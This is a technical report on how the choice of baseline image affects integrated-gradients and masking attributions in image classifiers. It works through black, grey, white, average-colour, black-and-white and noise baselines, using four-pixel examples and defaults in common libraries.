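# Baseline images for attribution in image classifiers: black, noise, blur and training-data baselines compared

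## What a baseline does in an attribution map

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "goldfinch" or "killer whale". An attribution method explains one of those scores by giving every pixel a number, positive if the pixel raised the score and negative if it lowered it. These numbers form an attribution map, which people usually view as a heatmap over the image. A pixel can only raise or lower the score relative to some reference. Many methods use a second image as this reference, called the baseline, which represents the input with its information missing.

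Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed the best-known method of this kind, integrated gradients (IG), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. IG runs the classifier on a series of blends between the baseline and the image and adds up how much each pixel moved the score along the way. There is no agreed baseline, because no image is empty in a sense that everyone accepts. The candidates in use (a black image, random noise, a blurred copy of the input, photographs from the training set) can produce quite different maps for the same prediction. For this reason, *FRInGe* (2026), a proposed modification of IG, says the baseline is not a harmless implementation detail. More generally, Sarpong and Commey's survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), says that every method that splits a prediction among its inputs needs a reference point, stated or not, and that no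 such method is free of assumptions.

### The score and the map

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compares several baselines using a typical classifier, Inception V4. This convolutional network sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset and gets more than 80% of the validation images right. Such a network first computes 1,000 logits, which are raw scores that can be any real number. A final step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. An attribution method explains a single number, so the user picks one class and either its logit or its probability. That number is $f(x)$, where $x$ is the image.

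Sarpong and Commey use the logit for $f$, while Sundararajan and colleagues define $f$ as a function with values between 0 and 1. The choice matters because a fall in another class's logit can raise the probability of "goldfinch" even if the goldfinch logit stays the same.

A colour image has three values per pixel, so the method produces three attributions per pixel, which the user adds together. Published heatmaps often discard some of the information in this sum. The images in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* show its absolute value, capped at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate the colour scale. These images show which pixels mattered but not in which direction, so they hide any change of sign caused by a change of baseline.

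### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

To explain a linear model's prediction, people multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, but it has a gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. The gradient, or the gradient times the pixel value, therefore looks like a reasonable attribution, and researchers tried it early.

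It fails when the score has saturated, that is, when it has levelled off around the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ with a slope of 1, and from there on it is flat. Take $x = 2$ as the input and 0 as the baseline. The function has gone from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the only variable that could be responsible. But the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit at all. Multiplying by the input does not help, as Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, a preprint, point out when they reuse the example: two times zero is still zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the broken requirement sensitivity. If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and get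 different scores, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution.

Real classifiers do the same thing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots Inception V4's score for the correct class along the line from a baseline to a photograph. The score rises sharply early on and then hardly changes, as one would expect of a good classifier. A goldfinch at 90% of its brightness is still plainly a goldfinch, so small changes near the original photograph barely affect the score, even when the network depends heavily on the pixels that change.

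### Integrated gradients

IG deals with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, including the stretch where the score was still moving. For pixel $i$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the network's input changes from the baseline to the image through blends of the two. The first factor is the difference between the pixel's values in the image and the baseline. The second is the gradient averaged over these inputs, which measures how strongly the score responds to the pixel.

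In the saturated example, the difference is $2 - 0 = 2$. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is 1/2. IG gives $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which equals the rise in the function.

That agreement is no accident. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the score at a point along the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

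Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. The right side is the sum of the IG attributions over all pixels. So

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

This property is called completeness. It also gives attributions their units, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) observe in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. An attribution of 0.3 means that the pixel accounts for 0.3 units of the change in score between baseline and image, and the sign gives the direction of the change. They add that IG is undefined unless the gradient exists almost everywhere along the line between baseline and input. For the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the gradient exists nowhere on the line, because the two variables are equal throughout.

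Completeness holds for every baseline, so it cannot help anyone choose one. The other formal results about IG do not help either, because they take $x'$ as given and concern only how to divide the difference in score. The 2017 paper claimed that IG is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable variables alike. Others later found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn established IG's uniqueness under different sets of axioms.

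The baseline enters the formula twice, determining both how far each pixel's value changes and which images the gradients are evaluated on. In the Inception V4 plots, the large gradients are concentrated at small values of $\alpha$, close to the baseline, so much of the attribution comes from the network's response to images that look more like the baseline than the photograph.

Nobody computes the integral exactly for a deep network. The practical version is a sum over $m$ evenly spaced blends:

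$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Completeness provides a test of whether $m$ is large enough. The attributions should sum to approximately $f(x) - f(x')$, and if they don't, more steps are needed. In the saturated example, the correct total is 1. With $m = 1$, the sum uses only the gradient at the input and gives 0. It gives 0.8 with $m = 5$ and 0.96 with $m = 25$. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, although they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model whose output was highly nonlinear. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses 500 and suggests judging the remaining gap against the size of the output. The test checks only the numerical approximation, so a map can pass it even if the baseline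 is poorly chosen.

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) treats the remedy for saturation as a hypothesis to test. IG adds up gradients from both the flat and steep parts of the path, and which part contributes more to the total has to be measured in each network.

### Why a pixel needs a stand-in

Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the baseline by the way people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they consider, at least tacitly, how things would have gone without it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the same idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a factor is present with one where it is absent. Cui and Fan compare the baseline to the reference point for a car's speed. Speed has meaning only relative to something, and people forget this only because the reference is usually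 the road.

For images, it is unclear what "without" means. The idea is well defined in cooperative game theory, the branch of economics from which IG derives. A game there assigns a value $v(S)$ to every coalition $S$, or group of participating players, so it still has a value when some players are absent. The Shapley value is a standard rule for dividing the total among the players. Players join one at a time in random order, and each receives the average amount by which the value rises when they join. IG corresponds to a continuous relative of this rule, the Aumann–Shapley method.

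A classifier offers no such option. It is a function of all its pixels at once, and it returns nothing for an image with a gap. Covert and colleagues put this formally: to remove features one needs a different function from $f$, one that also takes the set of present features and ignores the values of the rest, and somebody has to construct it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write down the simplest construction,

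$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}),$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. Features in $S$ keep their values from the image and all others take theirs from the baseline.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) explains that convolutional networks cannot take an image with missing pixels because they slide small filters across it, which requires a contiguous grid. Vision transformers are a partial exception. They cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a token, and process the tokens as a set, so some can be dropped. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses this ability and shows images that transformers still classify correctly with tokens dropped, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network, misclassifies the masked versions. Dropping tokens is not much help to IG as it stands. A token covers a whole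 patch (16 by 16 pixels in the experiments of Jain and colleagues) and is either present or absent, whereas IG needs to take gradients along a continuous path from absent to present.

A baseline has to use some pixel value to represent what the literature calls missingness, where the model does not have that pixel's information. Zero does not inherently represent missingness. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar among its inputs. A blood sugar of zero means that the patient is dying, not that the doctor forgot to measure it, so a baseline of zero compares every patient with a dying one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With an all-zeros baseline, the attributions depend on which gender the dataset codes as 0, because anyone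 with that code automatically gets an attribution of zero for gender. If the baseline is the average person, the coding makes no difference to the attributions.

### The two conditions of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues ask two things of a good baseline. The first is a score near zero. If $f(x') \approx 0$, the attributions add up to roughly $f(x)$ by completeness, and one can read the map as a breakdown of the score without keeping the baseline in mind. Their $f$ is a probability. If $f$ is a logit instead, a baseline with $f(x') = -10$ may have a class probability close to zero, but the attributions then add up to $f(x) + 10$. Researchers disagree about whether a baseline should score near zero, and a black image does not guarantee that it will. Cui and Fan fed one to an object detector and still got boxes and class scores.

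The second condition is that the baseline should convey a complete absence of signal. It is needed because the first is too easy to satisfy. An adversarial image is one altered by a tiny, carefully computed amount to change the classifier's output. A photograph of a microscope can be altered in this way until its score for "elephant" is zero. The image still shows a microscope, so if it is the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, the differences $x_i - x'_i$ carry the microscope's outline into the map. An empty baseline is supposed to ensure that everything in the map belongs to the input.

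Anyone can check the first condition by running the classifier once, but there is no formula for checking the second. The argument that black meets the second condition is that people would regard a black image as containing no objects. Sundararajan and colleagues say that an image of pure noise also meets it, but they prefer black partly because it gives cleaner edges in the attribution map. For text, they recommend an all-zero input that does not correspond to any valid text, so they do not require the baseline to be an input the model could encounter.

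In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) keep the first condition, a near-neutral output for the class in question, and call it "basic missingness". They also require the baseline to be a plausible image of its kind and close to the input, and they call the combination "semantic missingness". For a chest X-ray that shows disease, the ideal baseline is the same chest without the disease, which still contains a lot of signal. Their reason is that some conditions appear as something missing from the image. A collapsed lung, for example, can appear as a missing lung boundary, so a blank image represents a healthy chest poorly.

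The disagreement seems to be partly about what a baseline should lack. In 2017 this was the information in the pixels, whereas for Geiger and colleagues it is the thing the class names.

### Four pixels

A model small enough to work out by hand makes it possible to see what a baseline does without a deep network in the way. Let the image have four pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the score be

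$$f(x) = -x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + x_4 .$$

The image is $x = (0,\ 0.2,\ 0.9,\ 1)$, so $f(x) = 0 - 0.2 + 0.9 + 1 = 1.7$. The two dark pixels are part of the object. Their weights are negative, so the darker they are, the higher the score.

The model is linear, which means that the gradient for pixel $i$ is its weight $w_i$ at every point of every line. The average of a constant is that constant, and IG reduces to

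$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

For this image the attribution map is therefore

$$(x'_1,\quad x'_2 - 0.2,\quad 0.9 - x'_3,\quad 1 - x'_4),$$

and its entries add up to $1.7 - f(x')$, as completeness requires.

Pixel 1's attribution equals the baseline's value at that pixel, so it is zero if the baseline is black there. This is an instance of colour blindness, where IG gives zero attribution to any pixel that matches the baseline. Pixel 2 gets a positive attribution if the baseline is lighter than 0.2 and a negative one if it is darker, even though the model and the image are the same in both cases. Pixel 2's darkness keeps the score up only in comparison with a lighter pixel, so anyone who finds it obvious that pixel 2 supports the class is probably already using a lighter baseline.

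The example also shows that requiring a near-zero score does little to narrow the choice of baseline. The arbitrary image $(0.7,\ 0.1,\ 0.3,\ 0.5)$ scores exactly 0. As a baseline it gives the map $(0.7,\ -0.1,\ 0.6,\ 0.5)$, which adds up to 1.7 as it should. But the map counts one of the two dark object pixels in favour of the class and the other against it, only because the baseline is slightly darker than the image being explained at pixel 2. Infinitely many other images also score 0, and each gives a different map.

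The baseline also affects where IG computes gradients, which the example leaves out. The gradient is the same everywhere in a linear model but varies in a deep network, so a baseline that looks fine on the arithmetic above may still lead IG through images on which the network behaves erratically.

### Baseline and fill

Like IG, masking methods need a stand-in for missing pixels. They remove part of an image, run the classifier again and measure how the score changes. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) explains that most models need all their inputs, so removing some requires a convention for withholding them from the model. For images, the convention is to replace the removed pixels with other values. In this report, "fill" means those replacement values, and "baseline" means only the image $x'$ from which IG's path starts.

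The range of fills is much like the range of baselines. Covert and colleagues list zeros for occlusion, which covers one region at a time, and for RISE, which applies many random masks. They list default colours such as grey for the image version of LIME, which fits a simple model to the results of many maskings, blur for Meaningful Perturbations, and the output of a generative model for FIDO-CA. *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, instead lists grey for occlusion and the mean colour of the covered region for LIME. Both may be right about occlusion, because many networks receive images with the mean colour subtracted, and a zero then represents a greyish pixel, not a black one.

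In the four-pixel model, choosing a fill value is equivalent to choosing an IG baseline. Replacing pixel $i$ with a fill value $r_i$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is the IG formula with $r_i$ in place of $x'_i$.

The equivalence does not extend to nonlinear models. An example is $f(x) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with 0 as both baseline and fill. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to the input, $x_1$ is the smaller variable, so IG attributes 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Masking either variable alone lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each gets 1, and the attributions add up to 2, twice the actual change in score. The Shapley value gives each variable 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this function to contrast IG with the Shapley value, concede that preferring one of these two methods' answers is somewhat subjective.

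IG and masking also give the network different images. IG blends the baseline with the input, moving every pixel the same fraction of the way from one to the other, while masking leaves some pixels untouched and replaces the others completely. The distinction between "baseline" and "fill" matters most when a procedure uses both. An ablation test, for example, replaces the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest with a fill and measures how far the score falls. That fill can be a different image from the baseline used to compute the map.

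## Black, white, grey and other fixed-colour baselines

The simplest baseline is an image of one uniform colour, usually black. Sundararajan and colleagues used black for both of their image networks, one that classifies ImageNet photographs and one that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2020 survey, describes black as the default for images.

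A black image looks empty to people, gives cleaner edges than noise, and is a valid input, since a camera with its lens cap on would produce one. It also scored near zero on the networks of 2017. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) still gives this as the reason for choosing black, but adds that many later works dispute that black is the best option.

IG treats the baseline's value at a pixel as that pixel's absence, so using a black baseline means assuming that a missing pixel is black. This is true for some images. The IG tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, pads photographs with black bars where needed to make them square, and a black baseline correctly gives these empty bars an attribution of zero. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) tests an IG-based method on synthetic images of red or green bars against a noisy black background,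 where an all-black image is close to the same picture without the bar. In an ordinary photograph, though, a dark region may be a shadow, a tyre or the object itself.

### Colour blindness

Write $G_i$ for the average gradient at pixel $i$ along the path. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\, G_i .$$

A pixel that matches the baseline gets zero attribution because the first factor is zero, however large $G_i$ is. A pixel that nearly matches the baseline has its attribution scaled down. Against black, a pixel of brightness 0.02 needs an average gradient fifty times that of a white pixel to get the same attribution. In a colour image, the rule applies to each channel separately. A pure red pixel has zeros in its green and blue channels, so its attribution against black comes from the red channel alone. Only a completely black pixel is guaranteed zero attribution in all three channels.

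The best-known case is a photograph of a killer whale in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Inception V4 classifies it correctly with high confidence, but the IG map with a black baseline does not highlight the black parts of the animal, which are most of it. Other colours have the same problem. In an interactive figure, readers can pick any colour from a segmented image as the baseline, and the parts of the image with that colour then disappear from the map, even when they belong to the main object.

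According to the same article, this result has a logic. A baseline is supposed to represent missing features, and an attribution method should not mark missing features as important. If black means "missing", then the whale's back is already missing from the photograph and gets zero attribution. The mistake is applying that definition to an image where black carries information. Similarly, an all-zeros baseline would give no attribution to a blood sugar level of zero, even though that level would be fatal.

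Completeness makes this problem worse. It requires the attributions to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the pixels that differ from the baseline must account for the entire change in score. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a photograph of a black beetle. With a black baseline, the centre of the beetle gets no attribution, but bright pixels in the background get some. Someone who trusted that map might conclude that the network recognises beetles by their background.

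### Three colours on four pixels

The four-pixel model has the score $-x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + x_4$ and the image $(0,\ 0.2,\ 0.9,\ 1)$. For a uniform baseline of brightness $c$, the attribution map is

$$(c,\quad c - 0.2,\quad 0.9 - c,\quad 1 - c).$$

| Baseline | Its score | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, $c = 0$ | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Mid-grey, $c = 0.5$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
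| White, $c = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | 1.7 |

The weights add up to zero, so every uniform colour scores exactly 0 and meets the near-zero condition, but the maps still differ greatly. A black baseline ranks the two bright pixels highest, and a white baseline ranks the two dark ones highest. Both maps correctly account for the same score of 1.7, each relative to its own baseline.

Colour blindness accounts for the attributions of pixel 1 under black and pixel 4 under white. Pixel 2 under black shows a second effect, which gets less attention. Against a black baseline, the difference $x_i - 0$ is never negative, so an attribution always has the same sign as the average gradient. If a pixel supports a class by being dark, making it brighter lowers the score, so its gradient is negative and so is its attribution. In a model like this one, the attribution of such a pixel under a black baseline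 can be zero at most.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a black baseline to explain a network's prediction for a retinal photograph. The edges of the lesions get positive attributions and the interiors get negative ones, so they conclude that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. They may be right, but some retinal lesions are darker than their surroundings, and a network that relied on the dark interior would also produce negative attributions there. A second map with a white baseline would help distinguish these explanations, because the pixel value minus the baseline would then be negative, and the dark interior would get positive attributions if the network relied on it.

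The TensorFlow tutorial raises a similar doubt about a photograph that Inception V1 labels "fireboat". The attribution map highlights the water cannons and jets more than the boat, and the tutorial asks how the model would handle a fireboat that was not spraying water. The worry is sensible, but spray is usually close to white, so a black baseline gives it nearly the largest difference factor available. The map alone cannot show whether the jets stand out because the model depends on water or because the baseline favours bright pixels. The tutorial does suggest trying an all-white or random image as the baseline.

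Mid-grey looks best of the three baselines in the table only because the image contains no grey. All four pixels get positive attributions, but a pixel of brightness 0.5 would get zero, which is a problem for a photograph of an elephant under an overcast sky. Grey also halves the largest possible difference from the baseline, from 1 to 0.5, though this matters less because people mostly compare pixels within one map.

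A grey baseline does not avoid saturation either. In an example from *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, most of the rise in an Inception-v3 network's logit occurs in the first third of the path from grey to the photograph.

### When black is evidence for the class

A black baseline is a bigger problem for skin cancer images than for the killer-whale photograph, because the colour is part of the diagnosis. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 network to distinguish melanoma from two benign kinds of skin lesion, using 800 images of each. They reject the black baseline because black is strongly associated with melanoma. A black lesion's pixels are close to the baseline, so the difference factor is near zero and the lesion gets almost no attribution, whatever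 the network has learned about it.

They base their objection on the formula rather than on their printed IG maps, which use random noise as the baseline. With a black baseline, the formula gives zero only for pixels that are fully black. A dark brown pixel with a channel value of 0.2 still has a fifth of a white pixel's difference factor in that channel. But the healthy skin around a lesion is usually lighter than the lesion, so a black baseline would favour the skin, even though the lesion matters more to a dermatologist.

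Black has a further problem here that a change of display would not fix. A baseline should convey a complete absence of signal, but for this network a black image may contain one of the signs of the disease. IG would then measure how the photograph differs from an image that already contains some of the evidence. For retinal photographs, however, Margeloiu and colleagues note that black is a common baseline. Black can therefore be conventional in one branch of medical imaging and unusable in another. This fits the view of Schrouff and colleagues, who tried black and white baselines among others, that the best baseline will differ between applications.

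### The average colour and the normalisation trap

Another fixed colour is the average colour of the training set, computed separately for red, green and blue. Using it assumes that a missing pixel has the average colour, which seems more neutral than assuming it is black. For ImageNet the averages are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 on a scale from 0 to 1, a slightly brownish grey. In the four-pixel model, which has only brightness, an average of 0.45 gives the map $(0.45,\ 0.25,\ 0.45,\ 0.55)$, close to the one for mid-grey. The method is now blind to brownish grey instead of black, so a killer whale is no longer affected, but a weathered fence or a sparrow might be. An image filled with the average colour is also not typical of the training set, because hardly any photograph is that colour from edge to edge.

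Many people use this baseline without knowing it. Image networks often receive pixel values that somebody has already rescaled. A tutorial from PyTorch, another widely used machine-learning library, normalises each channel of the photograph before explaining the prediction:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the channel's ImageNet average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue). Setting $z = 0$ gives $x = \mu$. An array of zeros at this stage is therefore the average colour, about (124, 116, 104) on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Black is the array with −2.12 in the red channel, −2.04 in the green and −1.80 in the blue.

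Normalisation does not itself change the attributions for a given baseline image. It divides the difference $x_i - x'_i$ by $\sigma$ and multiplies the gradient by $\sigma$, so their product stays the same, and a straight path remains straight. But it does change which image the zeros represent. A user who passes zeros believing they are black gets a correct map for a different baseline. The completeness check will not reveal the mistake, because any baseline can pass it.

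The defaults in current software make this easy to get wrong. Captum, the main interpretability library for PyTorch, uses zero for every input value if the user supplies no baseline. The documentation for Alibi, a library of explanation methods, gives the same default. DEEL's *integrated gradients* page for the Xplique library lists a `baseline_value` parameter with a default of 0.0. These libraries use zeros as the baseline for whatever array the user supplies, whether or not it has been normalised.

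In example code written for a particular network, the colour of a zero baseline can be more definite. The default baseline in Keras' *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* is an array of zeros, which represents black because the code blends raw pixel values before preprocessing them. Zero is also black in the TensorFlow tutorial, which uses pixel values between 0 and 1 without further normalisation.

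| Software | Default or example baseline | What the zeros look like |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | 0 | Black for inputs from 0 to 1; average colour after ImageNet normalisation |
| Alibi | 0 | Same as above |
| DEEL (Xplique) | 0.0 | Same as above |
| Keras example | Array of zeros | Black |
| TensorFlow tutorial | Array of zeros | Black |

Some networks expect values from −1 to 1 instead, and for them an array of zeros is mid-grey. Xplique's parameter is a single number, so it cannot represent black after per-channel normalisation, when black has a different value in each channel.

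It can also be hard to tell, without reading a library's code, whether it creates the baseline before or after normalisation. Salesforce's *Integrated-gradient for image classification (PyTorch)* normalises images in a preprocessing function, so the colour that zero represents depends on whether the baseline goes through that function too. It is safest to create the baseline as an ordinary image, look at it, and preprocess it the same way as the photograph.

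Preprocessing can also affect the size of the attributions. The Keras example calculates the difference between image and baseline in raw pixel values, from 0 to 255, but the gradient with respect to preprocessed values, from −1 to 1. Its attributions are therefore 127.5 times too large and do not add up to the change in score. The heatmap looks the same because the factor is equal for every pixel. If the preprocessing used a different standard deviation for each channel, this mismatch would also distort the balance between colours.

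An all-zeros baseline can miss important black areas even when the user knows that zero represents black. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for a ResNet model trained on Imagenet dataset*, an example notebook for Alibi, notes that a black baseline always gives black areas zero attribution. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch*, the paper that introduced Captum, lists black images, white images and the average of the two as common choices, and says that users need to choose carefully.

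Captum's `multiply_by_inputs` option offers a crude workaround. Switching it off removes the difference factor and returns only the average gradients. In the four-pixel model, the result is $(-1,\ -1,\ 1,\ 1)$ for every image and every baseline. This avoids colour blindness, but the numbers add up to 0 instead of 1.7, and they describe how the model responds to changes, regardless of the values in this particular image. A breakdown of the score requires keeping the factor and changing the baseline.

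### Averaging black and white

XRAI, a method by Kapishnikov and colleagues, keeps the factor and uses two baselines. It divides an image into regions and ranks them by their IG attributions, which it computes once from black and once from white. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, 2020) describes this as averaging over the two baselines. On the beetle photograph, this produces attributions for both dark and bright pixels.

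Kapishnikov and colleagues justify pairing black and white baselines by noting that a pixel of brightness $x$ is at distance $x$ from black and $1 - x$ from white, so the two distances always add up to 1. They conclude that every pixel gets an equal chance of contributing.

The calculation uses absolute values, however, and IG does not. The signed differences are $x$ and $x - 1$. With $G_i^{b}$ and $G_i^{w}$ for the average gradients along the paths from black and from white, the averaged attribution is

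$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[x_i\, G_i^{b} + (x_i - 1)\, G_i^{w}\big] = \big(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,\frac{G_i^{b} + G_i^{w}}{2} + \frac{G_i^{b} - G_i^{w}}{4}.$$

In a linear model the two gradients are equal, so the last term vanishes, leaving exactly the attribution for a mid-grey baseline. In the four-pixel example, the average of $(0,\ -0.2,\ 0.9,\ 1)$ and $(1,\ 0.8,\ -0.1,\ 0)$ is $(0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.4,\ 0.5)$, which matches the mid-grey attribution. A pixel of brightness 0.5 would get $+0.5$ times its weight from black and $-0.5$ times its weight from white, and the two would cancel. So in a linear model, averaging the two baselines makes the attribution blind to mid-grey pixels instead of black ones, and takes twice as much computation as a single grey baseline.

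Any advantage over grey must come from the last term, that is, from non-linearity. Take a single pixel and a score that is highest for grey,

$$f(x) = 1 - |2x - 1|,$$

with the input $x = 0.5$. The score is 1 at the input and 0 at both black and white. IG from black gives $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, and IG from white gives $-0.5 \times -2 = 1$, so the average is 1. A mid-grey baseline equals the input and gives 0. Deep networks are highly non-linear, so averaging can help them with grey pixels, but the formula does not guarantee it, and the amount of help will vary from pixel to pixel.

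For a fully black pixel, the expression reduces to $-\tfrac{1}{2} G_i^{w}$, half of what a white baseline alone would give. The black baseline contributes nothing at such pixels, so the beetle's black pixels get all their attribution from the white baseline.

The evidence that the pair improves on black is fairly encouraging. Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well maps pick out objects that people had outlined in ImageNet images. On a scale where 1 is perfect, black alone scored 0.710 and the pair 0.729, a small gain. The pair also did better than black in their tests of prediction quality. They did not compare mid-grey, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a single grey baseline would have achieved. They prefer the pair to a set of random baselines partly because the pair gives the same map every time.

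A better choice of colour also cannot remove every misleading zero. Kapishnikov and colleagues simulated scores for a two-pixel image. The score was 1 when both pixels had the value 127 out of 255, and a random value below 0.5 otherwise. At the peak, a small change to either pixel makes the score collapse, so both matter equally. They also have the same value, so any uniform baseline gives them the same difference factor. IG still assigned zero to one of them in some runs, because the gradients along the path happened to cancel. XRAI therefore sums attributions over regions, which Kapishnikov and colleagues found more reliable than using single pixels.

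### The maximum-distance baseline

Colour blindness comes from pixels that lie close to the baseline, so another repair is to move the baseline as far from every pixel as possible. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* constructs this maximum-distance baseline by sending each value to the farther end of its range:

$$x'_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i < 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{if } x_i > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

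If a channel's value is exactly 0.5, either extreme can be used. The baseline now depends on the image, so it is no longer a fixed colour, but it still uses only the extreme values of each channel. The difference factor has a magnitude of at least 0.5 for every pixel, so no pixel gets zero attribution merely because of its colour.

In the four-pixel example, the baseline is $(1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0)$ and the map is $(1,\ 0.8,\ 0.9,\ 1)$. Each pixel gets the larger of its attributions from black and from white. Both dark pixels and both bright ones count in favour of the class, which seems to be what many people would want.

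The image scores 1.7 but the baseline scores −2, so the attributions add up to 3.7. They explain the difference between the image's score and that of a baseline that scores strongly against the class, so they can't be read as a breakdown of 1.7. Two photographs of the same class will also have different baselines with different scores, which makes their attributions hard to compare.

A more basic objection, and the article's reason for rejecting the baseline, is that it contains a lot of information about the image. The attributions therefore no longer compare the prediction with a lack of information. The baseline is close to a photographic negative. For the killer whale, it would be a mostly white animal with black patches and an outline as clear as the original's. Along the path to the photograph, the black and white parts fade to mid-grey, then separate again with their brightness reversed.

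The rule also creates a jump at mid-grey. Suppose a linear model gives two neighbouring pixels a weight of 1 each. A pixel with brightness 0.49 has a baseline of 1 and an attribution of −0.51, while a pixel with brightness 0.51 has a baseline of 0 and an attribution of +0.51. The attributions have opposite signs even though the pixels look the same to a person and have the same weight in the model. In a photograph of a grey wall, slight variations in brightness could therefore produce speckles of strong positive and negative attribution.

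## Random-noise baselines

With a single-colour baseline, IG assigns zero attribution to every pixel of that colour. Random baselines avoid singling out one colour, and two kinds are common. A uniform-noise baseline draws each channel of each pixel uniformly from the valid range, so it looks like television static and does not depend on the input. A centred Gaussian baseline adds Gaussian noise to every value in the input, which produces a grainy copy of it.

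Uniform and Gaussian noise baselines both represent a missing pixel with noise drawn independently of its neighbours. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are related, so someone who covered one pixel of a killer whale's back could guess its colour from the pixels around it. Under uniform noise, two adjacent pixels come within 0.1 of each other only 19% of the time. Over larger areas, uniform noise is too even. The average brightness of a 10 by 10 patch has a standard deviation of only 0.03 around mid-grey, so the image has no sky, ground or object. Gaussian noise keeps the photograph's large shapes, but the grain it adds is still independent from one pixel to the next.

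### One draw of uniform noise

With a single uniform-noise baseline, the blind pixels no longer share a colour and are scattered over the image. Each draw has a 10% chance of landing within 0.05 of a mid-range value. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 channel values, so up to about 15,000 of them have a difference factor close to zero. About one pixel in a thousand is nearly blind in all three channels.

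In the four-pixel model, the attribution map for a baseline $x'$ is $(x'_1,\ x'_2 - 0.2,\ 0.9 - x'_3,\ 1 - x'_4)$, so noise in a baseline pixel changes that pixel's attribution by the same amount. The draw $(0.1,\ 0.7,\ 0.85,\ 0.3)$ gives the map $(0.1,\ 0.5,\ 0.05,\ 0.7)$, in which pixels 1 and 3 are near zero. The draw $(0.8,\ 0.15,\ 0.2,\ 0.9)$ gives $(0.8,\ -0.05,\ 0.7,\ 0.1)$, in which pixels 2 and 4 are near zero instead.

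A value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$. Every weight in the model is 1 or −1, so each attribution also has a standard deviation of 0.29 across draws, which is about as large as pixel 2's average attribution of 0.3. Pixel 4 has a higher average attribution than pixel 3, but a single draw reverses their order about 40% of the time.

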